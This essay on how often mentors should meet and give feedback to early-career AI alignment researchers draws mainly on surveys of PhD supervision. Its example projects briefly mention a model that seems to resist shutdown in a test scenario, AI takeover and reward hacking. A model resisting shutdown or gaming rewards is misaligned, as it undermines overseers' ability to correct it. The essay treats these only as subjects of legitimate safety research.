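# How often to meet and how to give feedback when supervising early-career alignment researchers

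## Early-career researchers and the shortage of defined problems in alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as people want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers use the term in different ways. Some call a system aligned if it reliably does the task a user gives it. Others ask whether it creates or worsens harmful trends in society, such as the spread of misinformation. The oldest use concerns future systems far more capable than people, which might pursue their own goals and take control. Worry about such a takeover motivates most programs that train new alignment researchers.

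An early-career researcher may be a student, a doctoral candidate, a postdoc in the first years after the PhD, or someone arriving from another career. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of alumni of MATS, a large alignment fellowship, found that 40% of respondents had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. One mentor may therefore supervise both a newcomer who has never designed an experiment and someone who has defended a dissertation.

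The traditional way into research is a PhD, which takes several years under a supervisor at a university. Fellowships lasting a few months are now another way in. MATS, for example, ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22. The early-career researcher in such a program is called a fellow, and the experienced researcher who guides the work is called a mentor, the equivalent of a university supervisor. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) named this arrangement the "accelerated PhD model" and criticized it for steering people toward existing research agendas. Mistakes also matter more in a short program, because three months spent on a hopeless question is a small part of a doctorate but may be the whole of a fellowship.

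Mentors are scarce, too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. The field doubled in three years, so many current supervisors must be fairly new themselves.

### What a supervisor supplies

A research problem is often the most valuable thing a mentor can give a beginner. Beginners rarely know which questions are open, which are worth answering, and which they can answer in the time available. If the mentor provides the question, the beginner can start with the parts of research that are quicker to learn, such as writing and debugging an experiment.

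The mentor then helps design the experiments, including which one to run first, what simple method to compare against, and what result would count against the idea. The mentor also catches errors. Someone who has worked on a result for six weeks is badly placed to doubt it, and a mentor who has seen similar results fail knows which check to ask for. This help matters more than it would in a field with stronger outside checks. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research has little independent verification and weak incentives to reward negative results or hostile criticism. The mentor may be the only person who seriously tries to disprove a finding before it becomes public.

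Mentors also know the field, including things nobody writes down, such as which popular line of work has quietly stalled. They provide accountability. A fellow who has to explain the week's work to somebody is less likely to lose focus, and some people need outside pressure to drop a project that isn't working. Mentors also write references, which matter a lot when an employer has only one or two papers to judge by.

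In several of these functions, the mentor supplies research taste, meaning judgment about which problems to choose, which experiments to run and when to stop. Taste is slow to acquire because the feedback is slow. A coding mistake usually shows up within minutes or hours, but it can take weeks to learn that an approach was poor and months to learn that the original idea was. A mentor's opinion is an imperfect substitute for that feedback, but the fellow can get it the same day.

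*What influences PhD graduate trajectories during the degree* (McAlpine, Castello and Pyhaltö, 2020), a review of research on doctoral education, suggests that the supervisor may matter less than in the past, now that doctoral programs have more courses, more formal monitoring and more academics who assess a student's progress. Findings about doctoral supervisors therefore come from programs where students often had other help.

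### Three kinds of project

How much of this help a fellow needs depends on the project.

In a defined project, the mentor and fellow know the question, the method and the test of success from the start. For example, earlier researchers found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activation space. A fellow can repeat the procedure on a newer model and see whether removing the corresponding direction stops the refusals.

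In an open empirical project, the fellow still has to find the question, which can easily take more than half the project, but can test ideas by experiment within days or weeks. Suppose a model seems to resist shutdown in a test scenario and the fellow wants to know why. Perhaps the instructions contradicted each other and the model put its task first, or the scenario read like fiction. The fellow rewrites the prompt, runs it a few hundred times, and by evening one of the guesses looks much less likely.

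A conceptual project tries to state or formalize a problem, and no quick test shows whether an idea is right. One example, from the 2025 research agenda of the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is finding a formal definition of honesty. The team studies debate, a way of training AI systems through a game in which giving honest and accurate answers is supposed to be the winning strategy. Its current theory deals with correct answers, but a system can be honest and mistaken. A good definition of honesty might let the theory rely on weaker assumptions. A fellow could write a definition in a week, prove several theorems about it, and still have the wrong definition.

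Some projects fall between these categories. One example, mentioned in the same agenda, is to prove or disprove the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is, very roughly, the claim that when a circuit has an extremely unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it. The goal is clear, but nobody can tell the fellow in advance what method will work.

The most important considerations for supervision are how soon an error shows and who can spot it. In the refusal experiment, most errors show within hours, because the program crashes or the numbers on the original model don't match the published ones. The fellow can find these errors alone or with help from anyone who knows the code. In the shutdown project, a bad guess may last only a day or two. A subtler error, such as drawing a conclusion the experiment doesn't support, can go unnoticed for weeks, and it usually takes someone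 experienced with the method to spot it. A wrong definition of honesty may go undetected until somebody tries to build on it. Until then, only a few people are able to judge it, and they may disagree.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) draw a useful distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They write about AI agents that do alignment research, but say the basic difficulty affects human researchers too. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. On fuzzy tasks, such as interpreting what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge (anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus). Others are hard to supervise, by which they mean that human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

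Alignment has many hard-to-supervise tasks because nobody can measure the quantity of interest directly. Researchers can't put a very powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results carry over. Even the well-defined refusal experiment leaves researchers unsure what it implies for the safety of other models.

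This also limits what a mentor can do. Bowkis and colleagues list deciding which research directions deserve effort as a hard-to-supervise task, and fellows come to mentors for that judgment. They compare the problem to the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in without good evidence. Physicists corrected the error through repeated experiments, but that took decades. A mentor's approval of a conceptual idea is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than a mentor's approval of a piece of code.

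### Does alignment lack defined problems?

In an established science, a new doctoral student can usually pick up a problem that the field already recognizes. People disagree about whether a new alignment researcher can do the same.

Many people in alignment describe it as pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, defines this in *Pre-paradigmatic* as having no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organizers of a theory seminar write that the field has so far failed to state its core problems in satisfactory terms, and they partly blame training programs. If a program is meant to produce visible output within months, they argue, newcomers have to accept someone else's framing early and work inside it, and people who could have done foundational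 work end up on easier and less important questions.

The three meanings of "alignment" lend this view some support, because they can pull in opposite directions. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up is plainly progress for someone who wants reliable systems. Jha and colleagues note that someone worried about takeover may object to the same work, since it makes AI systems more competent without making them safer. A mentor and a fellow who have never discussed which meaning they have in mind could disagree about whether their project succeeded. (Bagiński, one of the three authors, was also a mentor at the AFFINE seminar, so these are not entirely independent witnesses.)

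Several lists of alignment problems have been published, however. An early one, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named five problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, alignment researchers at the AI company Anthropic each wrote up problems they considered important. SPAR's *Research Projects*, the catalog of another mentoring program, had 137 entries for spring 2026, although some lie outside alignment, such as one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*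 collects other such lists.

UK AISI makes the boldest claim of this kind. Its alignment team wrote in May 2025 that there were now enough well-defined problems for the number of theorists in alignment to grow tenfold without anyone inventing a new one. The team considers most of these problems modular, so a specialist in complexity theory or game theory could take one up without mastering the whole plan. But the team also writes in the same document that many of the open problems it lists "are not concrete enough to work on yet". Scalable oversight, one of the "concrete" problems of 2016, was still at the center of the team's agenda nine years later. A problem can therefore have a name and a literature long before it is ready for a beginner in a twelve-week fellowship.

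The two camps disagree less than they seem to. UK AISI published both the optimistic agenda and, a year later, the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on how much of alignment is fuzzy. The two are consistent if individual pieces of the work can be well defined while judging whether they add up to a safe system remains hard. Dovetail grants that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems a paradigm would have to handle. AFFINE accepts that well-defined problems are available but denies that solving them will fill the gaps in understanding. A fellow who wants a defined problem can therefore find one now, and the camps mainly disagree about how much solving it would help.

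Kuhn thought that paradigms gain acceptance by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. If he was right, a newcomer could find out which problems rival camps agree are important and try to solve one, without having to settle the foundations first.

AI is changing the supply of suitable projects. *AFFINE a retrospective* observes that models have become very good at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, and expects them to lag on problems that lack a frame. UK AISI's tenfold estimate predates much of that improvement. A specified project is still good practice for a beginner, but it probably contributes less to the field than it would have in 2025, because an AI agent may be able to do most of it. If so, mentors will spend more of their time on open empirical and conceptual work, where errors are harder to see.

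### Reading the evidence on supervision

Three quantities describe how much supervision a researcher gets. Cadence is how often the supervisor and researcher have scheduled meetings. Feedback latency is how long the researcher waits for a useful response to a question, result or draft. Contact hours are the hours a week a supervisor spends communicating with one researcher, in meetings or in writing.

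Meeting frequency and contact hours can vary independently. If a mentor meets a fellow for an hour every Monday and answers nothing in between, they have one contact hour a week, and a fellow who gets stuck on Tuesday waits six days for help. If the mentor also spends ten minutes each working day on messages, they still meet weekly, but contact rises to just under two hours and the wait usually falls to about a day. These two arrangements would look identical in a study that records only how often people meet.

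McAlpine and colleagues organize their review around retention, completion and satisfaction. Universities first worried about students dropping out, then began to track how many finished and how fast. Satisfaction became a common measure partly because studies link it to engagement and quicker completion. None of these outcomes measures the quality of the research, and completion means little in a fellowship with a fixed end date.

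Publication is a broad category, though it looks like a more solid measure. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the web forum LessWrong. Counting publications also penalizes a fellow who correctly abandons a bad idea after three weeks. Skill, the ability to do the next project with less help, is arguably what a mentor should care about most, and it's the hardest to observe. If a mentor supplies the whole plan and fixes every bug, the fellow may be satisfied and publish a paper but still not know how to choose the next problem.

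The direction of cause is also unclear. Suppose a survey finds that doctoral students who meet their supervisors every week finish sooner. The meetings may help, but supervisors may also give more time to students who are doing well, and students with good results may be keener to show them. The bias can also run the other way. If a supervisor calls extra meetings when a student is in trouble, frequent meetings will look harmful. Surveys that ask the same person about supervision and satisfaction have another problem, because a student who is happy with the degree may overestimate how available the supervisor was.

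Fellowships are also selective. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), and a typical cohort has around 120 places. The people selected might well have done good research without the fellowship. A meeting schedule that suits them may also be too sparse for an undergraduate on a first project.

Asking fellows what difference the program made helps only a little. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the strength of that result depends heavily on how many chose "possibly". Only 72 people responded, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a later survey with 123 respondents and warns that they were skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and that their answers are subjective views of the program's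 effect. A program the size of MATS could learn more by randomly assigning its fellows to different meeting schedules.

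## How often to meet

Without an experiment of that kind, the evidence on meeting frequency comes almost entirely from surveys of PhD students. In May and June 2025, the journal *Nature* surveyed 3,785 students in 107 countries. In *How does supervisor support shape PhD students' learning experience?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the data to compare how well time with a supervisor and the quality of the supervisor's support explain why some students are happier with their PhD than others.

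### Contact hours and satisfaction

In the survey, 51% of students reported spending less than an hour a week one-on-one with their supervisor, 38% reported one to three hours, and about 12% reported more than three. Li and colleagues call this "contact frequency", but it measures total time rather than how often students and supervisors met. The lowest group includes both students who meet their supervisor for 45 minutes every Monday and students who have barely seen their supervisor all year. The survey therefore provides no evidence against short weekly meetings.

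Li and colleagues then estimated how satisfaction differed between the three groups, allowing for factors such as the student's stage, working hours, age and gender. Students with one to three hours scored 0.484 points higher than students with less than an hour, and students with more than three hours scored 0.669 points higher. These gaps are roughly a third and a half of the standard deviation in satisfaction, which was 1.39 points. Most of the difference was between the lowest and middle groups. The top group scored only 0.185 points higher than the middle one, although moving a student up to it could easily mean doubling the supervisor's time.

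When Li and colleagues added students' ratings of their relationship with the supervisor, the research guidance and the career guidance, the two gaps shrank to 0.026 and 0.108, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding a fourth rating, of how well the supervisor supported the student's career plans, lowered them slightly further. The results were similar when the outcome was whether the PhD had lived up to the student's expectations, and when they controlled for money worries and experiences of harassment. They conclude that the quality of support matters more than contact time.

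### Why the effect disappeared

Contact time may have no effect by itself. Perhaps good supervisors also tend to make time for their students, in which case doubling a poor supervisor's hours would make very little difference.

But the same numbers would appear if contact time mattered a lot because it improved the guidance. Suppose two fellows have the same bug in their code, and it makes their results look better than they are. One meets the mentor weekly, and the mentor asks to see the raw outputs in week two. The other meets the mentor monthly and loses another two weeks to the bug. The first fellow will probably rate the research guidance higher and be happier with the project. The second analysis roughly compares only fellows who rate their guidance equally, so it leaves out this benefit of the extra meetings.

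Statisticians call the guidance in this example a mediator, a variable that carries the effect of one thing to another. Controlling for a mediator hides whatever effect passes through it. A single survey can't show whether guidance is a mediator or just something good supervisors provide along with their time. Li and colleagues partly accept the second reading, since they describe contact time as a condition that makes support possible, and they warn against treating any of their results as causal.

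Another problem is that the ratings of the relationship and the guidance come from questions about how satisfied students were with various aspects of the PhD, and the outcome is how satisfied the same students were with the PhD as a whole. When Li and colleagues added the ratings, the share of the variation in overall satisfaction that their model explained rose from 9% to 33%, but some of that rise probably comes from measuring the same feeling twice, and almost any estimate of hours would look weak next to predictors like these.

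The results also do not rule out a remaining benefit from time itself. The 95% confidence interval for more than three hours, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about −0.03 to 0.24 points.

A mentor considering an extra meeting wants to know its total effect, including any guidance given in it. The first set of figures is closer to that total but probably too high, because good supervisors, promising students and long conversations tend to go together. The second set is probably too low. On either reading, a meeting without useful guidance won't help much, so a program that only requires more meetings may gain very little.

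### Weekly, fortnightly or monthly

The most detailed survey of meeting frequency is Seeber and Horta's *No road is long with good company* (2021). In 2016, PhD students at two leading research universities, one in Hong Kong and one in South Korea, reported how often they met their supervisor. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how true it was that they had a good professional relationship with the supervisor and, separately, a good personal one. Seeber and Horta analyzed the answers of 971 full-time students and concluded that meeting at least once a week would be optimal.

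Seeber and Horta's numbers support this less clearly than one would expect. The table gives the plain averages for the professional relationship and the gaps that remained after they adjusted for differences such as field, the supervisor's research activity and how closely the two people's interests matched.

| How often they met | Students | Average rating | Adjusted gap from daily meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
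| Every day | 71 | 5.31 | (comparison group) |
| Several times a week | 254 | 5.38 | not significant |
| Once a week | 280 | 5.14 | not significant |
| Once every two weeks | 194 | 5.13 | −0.39 |
| Once a month | 128 | 5.15 | −0.45 |
| Once a semester | 20 | 3.45 | −1.30 |

In the unadjusted averages, satisfaction is indistinguishable between students who met their supervisors weekly, fortnightly and monthly. The weekly students were more satisfied only after the adjustment. Differences between fields could explain this. Other things being equal, students in education and the social sciences were more satisfied than natural scientists in this survey. If they also met their supervisors less often, as people in those fields often do, they would have raised the unadjusted average for monthly meetings, and the adjusted figures would be the fairer comparison.

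Seeber and Horta compare every group with the 71 students who met their supervisor daily. They don't report a direct test of weekly against fortnightly meetings, which is the choice most mentors face. Fortnightly meetings were significantly worse than daily ones and weekly meetings weren't, but that doesn't show that weekly meetings are better than fortnightly ones. Scores for the personal relationship seem to fall gradually as meetings become less frequent, rather than dropping sharply at a certain point. The adjusted gaps from daily meetings were 0.36 points for weekly meetings, 0.55 for fortnightly and 0.82 for monthly. The fortnightly and monthly gaps were statistically significant, and the weekly gap just missed the usual cutoff.

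The drop at the bottom of the table is much harder to explain away. Students who saw their supervisor once a semester rated the professional relationship nearly two points lower than everyone else did. Only 20 students were in this group, but surveys elsewhere show a similar drop.

F.R.S.-FNRS, the research funding agency of French-speaking Belgium, surveyed 857 people who had earned a PhD there between June 2018 and May 2021. Satisfaction with supervisors' guidance was highest among those who had met with them at least weekly. It was 78% among those who had met monthly and 52% among those who had met less often. The survey left out students who quit before finishing, and they may have had the worst supervision.

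The Belgian questionnaire also asked whether people had met their supervisor as often as they wanted. Most had, but 17% (144 people) wanted more meetings. A little over half of those 144 had met monthly or less, and only 13% of people who had met less than monthly said they were satisfied with that frequency. The published counts don't fully agree with each other, but they all link rare meetings with wanting more. According to F.R.S.-FNRS, meeting as often as they wanted had the most striking link with being very satisfied, more so than how often they met.

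Supervisors have good reason to ask a fellow what schedule would suit them, but less reason to accept a complete beginner's answer. Someone on a first project may be content with monthly meetings because they haven't noticed that their control condition is wrong.

How often people want to meet also depends on their field. In the Belgian data, nearly half of the doctoral candidates in the natural and life sciences met their supervisor at least weekly, while 60% of those in the social sciences and humanities met monthly or less. Candidates in the social sciences and humanities were also more likely to say they had met as often as they wanted, even after F.R.S.-FNRS controlled for how often they met. A fellow running experiments on language models is probably closer to the natural and life scientists, since there are new results to look at every few days.

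### Finishing and dropping out

A few studies look beyond satisfaction, at whether students finish.

*Doctoral supervisors’ and supervisees’ perceptions on supervisory support and frequency of supervision* (Anttila, Pyhältö and Tikkanen, 2023) surveyed 768 doctoral candidates and 561 supervisors at a Finnish research university. Candidates who received supervision at least once a month were more satisfied with it than those who received it less often (5.8 against 4.6 on a 7-point scale) and were less likely to have considered dropping out. They also expected to finish in 4.9 years, against 7.2 for the rest.

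Part-time study may explain some of the 2.3-year difference, since 38% of the candidates were part-time. They met their supervisors less and presumably took longer for reasons unrelated to meetings. The comparison did not adjust for this, and it used candidates' own forecasts instead of actual completion dates. The link with thoughts of dropping out was statistically significant but weak, with a correlation of about 0.08, calculated from the published test. The study divides candidates only at once a month, so it can't show whether weekly meetings are better than monthly ones.

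In a survey by Anttila and colleagues, 43% of supervisors said they supervised each candidate weekly, but only 26% of candidates said they received weekly supervision. Contact less than once every six months was reported by 7% of candidates and 1% of supervisors. The survey didn't match candidates with their own supervisors, so the two groups may partly describe different relationships. Anttila and colleagues offer another explanation, that supervisors count seminars and group meetings while candidates count only one-to-one conversations. Either way, a program that wants to know how often its fellows meet their mentors should ask the fellows.

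The largest study, *Impact of Ph.D. training* (Shibayama and Kobayashi, 2017), used a national survey of people who had left PhD programs in Japan in the 2012 academic year. About a year and a half later, 5,052 of them answered questions about their training and their careers since. They reported how often their official supervisor had given them instruction, using a five-step scale from never to once a week or more. Just over half (52%) reported once a week or more.

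Students who received more frequent instruction were slightly more likely to get their degree on time. Each step up the frequency scale was associated with about 15% higher odds. For a student with a 50% chance of finishing on time, moving up one step, from one or two sessions a month to weekly sessions, would correspond to a chance of about 53%. The association held when Shibayama and Kobayashi accounted for why students had started a PhD, and they argue that frequent supervision helps students finish. They also acknowledge that supervisors may have adjusted their effort to a student's ability, which the survey could not measure directly.

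Each step up in how often supervisors gave instruction raised the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by about 78%. It made no detectable difference to publications in the sample as a whole. At lower-ranked universities, people who had received more instruction from their supervisor published slightly less, probably because struggling students needed more help. The frequency of instruction also had no clear link with wages in jobs outside academia.

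This pattern should make one cautious about every satisfaction survey above. Satisfaction was far more sensitive to frequency than finishing on time was, and research output didn't clearly respond at all. Instruction from senior students and postdocs also went with higher satisfaction, although it did not go with better results on any other outcome. Shibayama and Kobayashi conclude that students can be satisfied with training that hasn't improved their performance. (Some of the benefit may have come later than the survey could detect, since eighteen months is a short time in which to publish.)

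*Using Astin's I-E-O model to explain the supervisor's role in doctoral outcomes* (Bekova and Maloshonok, 2025) has the best outcome measure. The researchers matched surveys of 610 doctoral students at a selective university in Moscow with official records and public websites showing who had earned a degree by the end of 2021, so the outcome didn't depend on students' own ratings. Students who met their supervisor at least weekly were no more likely to finish than others, after controlling for other things the supervisor did and for the characteristics of both student and supervisor.

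Bekova and Maloshonok then treated weekly meetings and eight other activities, such as commenting on results, recommending literature and editing drafts, as signs of one underlying quantity, the supervisor's involvement. Students with more involved supervisors were more likely to finish. Only one of the three versions of this model fit the data acceptably, so its exact structure is open to some doubt. Still, the result resembles the one from the *Nature* survey, and finishing is a much more objective outcome than the survey's. Regular meetings seem to be part of what good supervisors do, but they don't show much effect when analyzed separately.

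Such studies can easily mislead. In the Moscow study, the only activity that predicted completion by itself was help with finding reviewers for the dissertation. But a Russian student can't defend a dissertation without reviewers, and supervisors usually look for them in the final year, so the students who received this help may simply have been the ones about to finish.

None of these studies tested whether students who met their supervisor more often became more skilled researchers, which is the biggest gap in this literature for someone training alignment researchers. The closest measures are publications and wages in the Japanese survey, and they reflect skill only loosely. Weekly meetings might help a fellow finish their current project but not help with the next one.

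### How frequency changes over a project

Supervisors and students rarely keep to one meeting schedule, though most surveys ask for a single figure covering several years. Heath (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of PhD Students' Views of Supervision*, collected questionnaires from 355 candidates at the University of Queensland as they submitted their theses. In the early stages, 67% had formal meetings at least every two weeks. Meetings became less frequent in the middle of the PhD and more frequent again toward the end. Among candidates who met at least every two weeks, 70% to 85% were satisfied with various aspects of their supervision.

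Interviews with supervisors and doctoral students in New Zealand help explain the dip. They come from a project on supervising Māori doctoral students, which McKinley, Grant and colleagues turned into a short guide, *Making the most of supervision meetings*. One supervisor described meeting a student every fortnight even before enrollment, until the student knew what he was going to do and why. Much of that work was deliberately ruling things out. Once the student had a research plan and ethics approval, the supervisor went back to monthly meetings, then put in a lot of time again when there were several chapters to read.

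Meetings cluster where there are decisions to make. At the start, the student has to settle on a question and a design, and a mistake there affects everything that follows. At the end, the student needs someone to read drafts quickly. In between, the student may spend months collecting data according to a plan they have both already agreed on, and the supervisor may have little to add.

Students can also go off course in the middle of a project. Another supervisor in the same guide found that when meetings were three months apart, students could get a long way down the wrong path before anyone noticed. McKinley and colleagues suggest that a steady pace of meetings makes this less likely and probably helps students keep their momentum. The Queensland figures record how often people met, but not whether the dip helped anyone. Some students may have needed fewer meetings, and others may have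 been avoiding their supervisors because they had nothing to show.

Seeber and Horta repeated their analysis using only first- and second-year students, who at those two universities were still taking courses, and got very similar results. This is mild evidence against the idea that only beginners appreciate frequent meetings. However, the results are about satisfaction, and the whole sample used for comparison included the same beginners.

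Alignment projects often lack a quiet middle stretch. A doctoral student in epidemiology may spend a year collecting data under a fixed protocol, but a fellow trying to find out why a model resists shutdown may change the question several times in a month, because each experiment rules something out. For supervision purposes, that fellow is still at the beginning until the question settles, which could be in week two or week seven of a three-month program.

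### When meetings are too frequent

The clearest complaint about too many meetings comes from one student in *Doctoral level research and training capacity in the social determinants of health* (Ali, Shet and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed and interviewed students and supervisors at eight institutions in India, China, Oman and Vietnam. Her supervisor wanted to see her every day, and every meeting brought changes. She would be told to look at physical activity, for example, and then to cancel it when she had already done a lot of the work. She thought highly of the supervisor but still found it very hard to make progress. Infrequent supervision was far more common in the study, with 17 of 31 supervisors meeting their students monthly and only six meeting them weekly.

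The changes of plan hurt her more than the meetings themselves. Short, almost daily contact is normal in laboratory sciences, according to McKinley and colleagues, and the students in Hong Kong and South Korea who met their supervisor several times a week gave the highest ratings. But daily meetings make it easy to change plans too often. A mentor who sees a half-finished experiment every day is tempted each time to suggest something more interesting, and a junior researcher may treat each suggestion as an instruction. A mentor who meets someone daily therefore needs to make clear which remarks are ideas and which are decisions. It also helps to leave changes of direction until an experiment has had time to produce a result.

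More contact may also be unwelcome when the relationship is bad. *Risk of Interruption of Doctoral Studies and Mental Health in PhD Students* (González-Betancor and Dorta-González, 2020) examined which students would change nothing about their PhD. Among students who had suffered discrimination or bullying, those who spent one to three hours a week with their supervisor answered more positively, but those who spent more than three hours did not. Among students who had experienced anxiety or depression, those who spent more than three hours also answered more positively, and the results for contact time were almost the same as in the whole sample. The supervisor may have been part of the problem in some cases, and a program should then offer the student someone else to talk to instead of another meeting.

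A more common worry is dependence. Seeber and Horta review the argument that supervisors who are too involved end up doing the student's thinking, so the student never learns to work alone. Bekova and Maloshonok repeat the warning at the end of a paper that otherwise recommends more involvement. The worry is plausible, and it matters in a field that badly needs people who can find their own problems. But neither survey measured independence, and Shibayama and Kobayashi mention excessive control as a possible harm that they couldn't test. Meeting frequency is also a poor measure of control, because a mentor can meet a fellow three times a week and mostly ask questions, or meet once a month and hand over a list of tasks.

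Meetings also take up the mentor's time. In Seeber and Horta's data, students whose supervisor had more PhD students were less satisfied with the professional relationship, even after allowing for how often they met. Perhaps the meetings were shorter, or the supervisor arrived less prepared. A mentor who meets weekly with eight people may not remember what any of them did the week before.

### A default for each stage

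Weekly meetings are the best-supported default early in a project, while the question or design is still unsettled. The evidence for choosing weekly over fortnightly is thin: the adjusted ratings from Hong Kong and South Korea, a small difference in timely completion in Japan, and experienced supervisors' tendency to meet most at the beginning. But all three favor weekly meetings, and an unnecessary meeting takes only an hour of two people's time, whereas meeting too rarely at this stage can waste most of a project.

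Fortnightly meetings are reasonable in a doctorate or a postdoc once the plan has settled and the fellow can spot most errors without help. No survey shows that a student in this position loses much by meeting fortnightly. Weekly meetings make sense again when the fellow is writing, since drafts need quick reactions and there is usually a deadline. Meeting less than monthly is hard to defend at any stage, because satisfaction falls sharply at that frequency in every survey that covers it.

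These intervals don't transfer directly to fellowships. The full-time candidates in Heath's survey took a median of 3.2 years, so a month was less than 3% of their PhD. In a twelve-week fellowship, a month is more than a third of the program, and a fellow who meets the mentor fortnightly has only six meetings, at least one of which will be taken up by introductions and logistics. Fellows in a program that short should therefore meet their mentors weekly throughout unless there is a specific reason not to. This recommendation is based on the arithmetic and on how much harm an undetected mistake can do, and a survey of PhD students couldn't confirm it.

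If a mentor can't spare a full hour every week, it's probably better to shorten the meetings than to space them out. *Successful and sustainable undergraduate research in data science* (2023), a set of recommendations for people supervising students on their first projects, favors 20 minutes every week over 45 minutes every two weeks. The weekly schedule takes slightly less of the mentor's time and lets a student who gets stuck ask for help sooner, before the research stalls. This is advice rather than a tested result, but it suits beginners, who often don't realize they are stuck until somebody asks what they've been doing.

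## Feedback between meetings

With weekly meetings and no feedback in between, a fellow waits three and a half days on average for help, if problems turn up evenly through the week. The harm from waiting depends on what the fellow needs.

### What a delay costs

Technical faults are the simplest case. If a training job crashes on startup, the experiment stops until somebody fixes it, so waiting two days for help can delay the work by two days. An hour or two of struggling with a bug is good practice, but by the third day the fellow is mostly frustrated and learning little. The helper doesn't need to understand the research, so another fellow who had the same error last month will often be faster than the mentor.

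A doubtful result is more dangerous than getting stuck, because the fellow can keep working. Suppose that on Monday a model seems to resist shutdown twice as often under one prompt as under another, and the fellow spends the week on follow-up experiments. On Friday the mentor notices that the scoring script counts empty replies as resistance. By then the fellow has lost most of a week's work without ever feeling stuck.

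Comments on a draft can usually wait a few days, because the researcher nearly always has another section to write or a missing experiment to run. Close to a deadline, they can't wait, because even thorough comments can't improve the submission if they arrive a day late.

A mentor's judgment about the direction of a project may improve with a short delay, because a reply sent within minutes of seeing a disappointing plot is only a first reaction. The student in Ali and colleagues' interviews whose supervisor changed the plan every day would probably have been better off with slower advice. Questions about direction shouldn't wait for weeks, since a wrong direction can waste more time than anything else, but the next scheduled meeting is normally soon enough.

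Delayed feedback does the most harm when the problem is a technical fault or a doubtful result. A fellow whose code has crashed can ask for help, but one who has misread a result doesn't know to ask, so the mentor needs some way to see the work without waiting for a request.

### Experiments on the timing of feedback

Psychologists have studied feedback timing for decades, mostly with tests of factual knowledge. In a typical experiment, people study some facts, take a test, see the correct answers either immediately or after a delay, and later take another test. In the early 1960s, several experiments found that delayed feedback led to better scores on the later test, although researchers had expected immediate feedback to work better.

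According to *Learning from Feedback* (Smith and Kimball, 2010), Kulik and Kulik reviewed this research in 1988 and found an advantage for delayed feedback in seven of the eight studies that used multiple-choice tests five to seven days later. They concluded that immediate feedback was preferable in studies closer to ordinary teaching. Smith and Kimball's own count of 39 studies was also mixed, with 16 favoring delayed feedback, 12 favoring immediate feedback and 11 showing no significant difference.

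Delaying feedback might help for two main reasons. People may forget their wrong answers, which makes the right ones easier to learn. Or delayed feedback may work like a second study session, and people remember things better when they study them on separate occasions. Smith and Kimball tested these explanations with trivia questions. Delay made people more likely to keep answers they had already got right, but it had very little effect on whether they corrected their mistakes.

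This weakens the case for delaying feedback in supervision, because a mentor's comments are mostly about mistakes, and fellows don't need help remembering what they got right, such as a sound control condition.

Timing seems to matter even less in real courses. *ManyClasses 1* compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback a few days later in 38 college classes. The estimated effect on later performance was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and none of 40 characteristics of the classes and students credibly changed it. The experiment covered more than 2,000 students, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021), so it would probably have detected a large general effect. There were hints that delay helped modestly in some kinds of class, but the sample included few of these.

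Smaller studies have conflicting results on feedback timing. *Timing's not everything* (2024) reported no discernible difference between immediate and delayed feedback in multiple-choice practice for medical education. *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning*, a 2023 review of language teaching, concluded that immediate correction was at least as effective as delayed correction.

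One result in favor of delay deserves more attention because it tested whether students could apply ideas to new problems. In *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences*, students in an upper-level engineering course got homework feedback either right after the deadline or a week later. Those who waited did better on exam questions that posed new problems about the same concepts. They still reported that immediate feedback had helped them most. Fellows' opinions of fast replies may be just as unreliable.

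Some other evidence favors immediate feedback for skills that resemble research taste, which partly involves sorting, such as telling a real effect from an artifact. In one experiment from *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, a 2025 study, people learned to sort cases into categories. Average accuracy was 82% with immediate feedback and 74% with deferred feedback. The true gap may be larger, because the study excluded people who never reached the learning criterion, 17 with deferred feedback and three with immediate feedback. But the result may not carry over to supervision, because participants practiced in blocks of 100 trials, while a fellow may see two or three important results in a month.

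### How far this carries over

*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review, gives a common explanation for why classroom studies favor immediate feedback while laboratory studies often don't. Students in a busy course may have moved on by the time delayed comments arrive, and never read them. Physicians are probably motivated enough to read feedback whenever it comes, so the review suggests that delayed feedback may suit them better, though it notes that this needs testing.

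Fellows' projects can change within days. Careful comments that arrive on Friday are of little use if the fellow abandoned the experiment on Wednesday, however keen the fellow is to read them.

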